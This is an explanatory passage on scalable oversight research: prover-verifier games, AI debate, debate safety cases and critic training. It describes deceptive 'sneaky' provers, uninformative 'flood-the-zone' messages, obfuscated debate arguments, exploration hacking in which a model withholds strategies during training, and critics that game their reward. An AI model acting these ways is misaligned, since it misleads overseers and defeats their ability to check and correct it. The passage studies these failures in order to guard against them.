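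The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the answer is "yes" for half the problems and the verifier can't solve them alone. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover commits first to uninformative messages, the verifier's best response is always to output one half, and the prover's loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the messages led the verifier to output 0.8 for half the problems and 0.2 for the rest, the average loss would be 0.92. Fully informative messages would make the loss infinite, because the verifier would output 0 whenever the answer was "no".

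A prover that commits first therefore does best by sending useless messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. The verifier then outputs one half, like the discriminator of an ideal GAN, even though right and wrong answers still differ.

If the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds, the equilibria are exactly the rules with two properties:

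- **Completeness**: some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is "yes".
- **Soundness**: no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is "no".

The verifier gains from moving first because the prover will supply valid proofs if nothing else convinces the verifier. If both commit at the same time, there is still an equilibrium with a complete and sound rule, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a rule, it can choose "always yes" or "always no" to fit that problem, so it has no reason to learn to check proofs.

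Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a similar game to train language models on grade-school mathematics. Each round has two steps:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether solutions from earlier provers are correct, using the known answers.
2. A larger prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

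In the theoretical version, a sneaky prover gets a higher reward for any wrong solution than for any correct one, even if the verifier rejects the wrong one. Without this rule, a prover that could no longer fool the verifier might switch to correct solutions, and the verifier would then have no wrong solutions to reject.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, it accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one at equilibrium. If half the solutions come from the helpful prover and half from the sneaky one, each verdict provides one bit of information about whether the solution is correct. But the helpful prover is always correct at this equilibrium, so verdicts on its solutions alone would give an overseer no new information.

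In practice, the verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds of training. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. This training may therefore make it easier to deceive an overseer who reads the solutions without the verifier's help.

Training for checkable solutions also reduced accuracy. The prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A "translator" rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them. In the faithful role the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role it argues for a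 wrong one.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems, the faithful translator on 56.9 percent, and a prover trained in the ordinary game on 22.3 percent. They note that the ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it had no separate reasoning step. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The separation also changes what the verifier's verdict means at equilibrium, because the solver can still be wrong, and when it is, the verifier rejects the faithful translation of its answer. If the solver is right 57 percent of the time, an ideal verdict would remove all 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct.

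In both games the verifier learns from problems with known answers, so errors in the answer key would carry over into its verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers from the same family of models as the helpful prover. A more capable prover might still find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### Debate

In AI debate, two models argue about an answer and a human judges the debate, so training doesn't need an answer key. The debaters usually break a claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step, then to a library that step uses, and finally to the library's installed version.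 The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the equilibrium that a debate should have, in which both debaters are honest because neither could earn more with a dishonest answer. As in the courtroom example, the overseer can then rely on the answer because the opponent would refute a false one.

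This protection fails if nobody can find the flaw. In an **obfuscated argument**, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that a flaw exists, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. In ordinary debate, a debater has to identify a specific flaw to defeat an argument, so the dishonest debater can force a draw. The verdict then no longer distinguishes the sound argument from the unsound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

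Their own design gives the two debaters different tasks. The prover, Alice, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob can assign low probabilities to many subclaims without finding the flaw, and Alice cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

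Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. As at a GAN's equilibrium, one side can no longer find the other's errors. But here that side is Alice, who is trying to prove the claim, so her failure counts against it.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 100 independent subclaims, each of them true. If Bob lowers each probability from 1 to 0.99, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37 percent. A conclusion that needs only 80 of the 100 would hardly be affected. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires a **stable** argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability,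 which the 2026 version corrects.)

An honest Bob is guaranteed to win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. At equilibrium, a verdict in Alice's favour is therefore good evidence for her claim, while a verdict against her may mean that the claim is false or that it has no stable argument. If few true claims in some field had stable arguments, the judge would reject nearly everything and the verdicts would carry little information.

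### Whether debate training reaches equilibrium

These results describe the equilibrium, so an overseer also needs evidence that training has come close to it. Buhl and colleagues set out what that evidence would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument about equilibrium has three parts:

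- A pair of models that plays close to the equilibrium exists and needs only a realistic amount of computation.
- Training has settled, so that further training brings little improvement to either debater.
- The point where it settled is close to an equilibrium over all the strategies available to the models, and not just over small changes to the current ones.

A mathematical proof could support the existence claim, and training records could show that progress has levelled off. The remaining claim is the hardest to support because two kinds of failure could look like successful training from outside. Training might get stuck at a poor solution, or the models might engage in **exploration hacking**, which means deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never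 using it.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward stays about the same, that is some evidence she was not holding back. Like the duality gap test for GANs, this check can mislead if the further training stalls.

Even an exact equilibrium would not make the verdicts reliable if the judge made systematic mistakes. Random errors should average out over training, but if the judge consistently favoured a certain kind of false claim, the debaters would learn to make such claims. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They don't think anyone could currently use their sketch to make a strong case that a system is safe.

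### Critics rewarded for improvement

A critic can also earn its reward by helping the generator. In *Critique-RL* (2025), by Xi, Huang and colleagues, the generator answers a question, the critic assesses the answer and suggests changes, and the generator revises it. Both models benefit from a correct revision, so the critic has no opponent trying to make its verdicts useless.

At first, the critic was rewarded only for the result of the revision. Its suggestions became more useful, but it did not become better overall at judging whether the original answer was right. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. Another version gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. That critic suggested changes too often and made some correct answers wrong.

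A critic can earn this kind of reward without giving an accurate verdict. Suppose the critic always writes "check your third step", and the other model makes a change only when it finds a mistake there. The comment could improve the answers and earn the critic a high reward, but an overseer couldn't learn from it which answers were wrong.

Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic with a reward for correct verdicts, then added a reward for successful revisions while keeping the first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02 percent on tasks like those used in training and 5.70 percent on others. A critic that has fully learned this combined objective should still mark an answer as wrong when it estimates that the answer is wrong. Its verdicts would become constant if the answering model were always correct, or if the critic could no longer detect the remaining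 mistakes.

Creative writing has no answer key to base such a reward on. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model judge whether the critic identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The quality of the revised text alone would be a poor reward, because a good writer may improve a text while ignoring the critic.

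They also found that larger critics wrote better-looking critiques but, on average, hardly helped the same writer improve any more than smaller critics did. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the new score helped more than a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training. When they trained the critic and the writer in turn, the writer's score on one writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72 out of 100.

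At an ideal equilibrium of this training, the critique identifies a weakness that the current writer can fix, which may not be the most serious one. If a story has a clumsy opening that the writer can repair and a contradictory plot that it can't, the critic gets more reward for pointing out the opening. An overseer who took the critique as a full assessment would miss the contradiction. The critiques could also lose their value if the critic learned to invent weaknesses that impress the judge.
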